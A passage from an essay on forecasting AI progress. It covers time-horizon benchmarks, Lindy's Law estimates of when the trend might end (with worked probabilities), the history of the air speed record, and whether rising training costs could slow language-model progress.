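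If the gap stayed at 33-fold, extrapolation would still be useful. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months each, real work would follow the benchmark about 20 months later. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay is getting longer. Naam's benchmark figures are partly extrapolations because they convert scores on a different index into time horizons. Researchers also change which tasks they give to AI. Both make the size of the gap uncertain, but only a very large error could account for all of it.

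Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but all three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress may follow a different rate in work that people have to judge, and there is much less data to measure it.

### How long do trends last?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, since nothing grows forever, but argues that this doesn't tell us when growth will slow. He is responding to people who raise the point against every rising graph. United Nations forecasters have repeatedly and wrongly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters have made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. Alexander puts Ge and colleagues first in a mock hall of fame for such errors,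 which is a little unfair given their stated aim.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. An epidemiologist can say roughly when an epidemic will peak, because the number of people left to infect is known. For someone who knows nothing about the cause, Alexander proposes Lindy's Law as a default, under which a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. If AI's current trend began in 2019, it had lasted seven years by 2026 and should last about seven more. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

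The calculation assumes that people are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, as likely to be near the beginning as near the end. The trend has lasted a years so far. It will last at least another s years only if the present falls within the first a / (a + s) of its life, and the chance of that is a / (a + s). So:

Chance that it ends within s years = 1 − a / (a + s)

With a = 7 and s = 2, this is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

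Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution, and Alexander admits to not knowing what it would mean for AI to follow one. Its general form raises the fraction to a power:

Chance that it ends within s years = 1 − (a / (a + s))ᵏ

The 22% assumes that k is 1, which makes the median remaining time seven years. The average is then infinite, because a few trends last enormously long. If "about as long again" refers to the average instead of the median, k has to be 2, and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises to 40%.

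The starting date matters even more:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within two years (k = 1) | Ends within two years (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 years | 13% | 23% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019, his start of the "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024, when the time horizon sped up | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

Alexander's wording fits the last row best. He says the forecast for how much longer a trend will last should be the time since it last changed shape, and growth in the time horizon sped up around 2024. That would make another change within two years about as likely as not, though it could be another acceleration rather than a slowdown.

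The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people start arguing about a trend after it has become impressive and stop soon after it ends. Nobody is as ignorant about AI as the rule requires. Forecasters know roughly how much computation developers can afford and how fast algorithms are improving, and Alexander says anyone with a model of these things should use it instead of the rule.

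*METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow down in 2026 or 2027 because spending on trial-and-error training could not keep growing so fast. Developers began by spending very little on it, so they could increase that spending much faster than their total budget. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The time horizon showed no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, but the forecast runs to the end of 2027. If the pace hasn't fallen by then, the forecast was wrong.

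### Why aircraft stopped getting faster

The air speed record shows that a trend can stop after decades. Propeller planes got steadily faster until they approached their limit, and jet engines then raised the record further. The record reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour in 1976, after several kinds of engine, and has stayed there. It was a series of sigmoids that looked like one long rise, much like the product of sigmoids that Ge and colleagues described.

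Fitting a curve to past progress in aircraft would have given the wrong forecast twice. In the early 1940s, someone studying propeller planes could have seen that they were near their limit and wrongly concluded that all aircraft were. In 1976, someone looking at the whole record would have seen 73 years of progress, and Lindy's Law with k = 1 would have given a 3% chance that it would end within two years, but it had already ended. One failure doesn't refute a rule that allows for a 3% chance, especially when the example is famous because progress stopped. Alexander thinks progress ended because the last engines had reached their limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for better ones. An engineer could have worked out that limit, and an economist could have predicted that nobody would pay to get past it.

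In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) asks whether cost could stop progress in language models as it helped stop supersonic air travel. When Boeing developed the 747 in the 1960s, its main project was a supersonic airliner, and some people thought commercial space travel would come soon after. Sixty years later, most airliners still look like the 747. Supersonic planes were loud and cost too much to build and fly, and most passengers would not pay several times the fare to cross the Atlantic in half the time.

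Raffel cites estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises about fivefold a year and that OpenAI has spent about $10 billion on training. The $10 billion covers more than one model, but spending that rose fivefold a year from there would reach $1.25 trillion in three years, about 4% of what the American economy produces annually. Spending on training will almost certainly have to grow more slowly before the end of the decade, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

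Slower spending would not stop progress as completely as it stopped the speed record. Raffel also cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. If cost tracks computation, growth in spending and efficiency together multiply effective computation about 14-fold a year. With spending frozen, only the 2.8-fold gain would remain. If the time horizon keeps pace with effective computation, its doubling time would then lengthen from four months to about ten. Even that may be optimistic, because researchers need computation for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

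Raffel also doubts that most users need better models. When Willison asked Fable to fix a small fault in an app's interface, it built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, and suggests that developers work on making good-enough models smaller.

But the best model doesn't have to suit every customer. Air forces kept paying for faster planes after airlines had lost interest, and drug companies or AI developers might pay for a model more capable than everyday tasks require. Whether there are enough such buyers to justify a $50 billion training run depends on how much those buyers earn from the models they already have. Those earnings appear in company accounts, not in a curve fitted to the time horizon.
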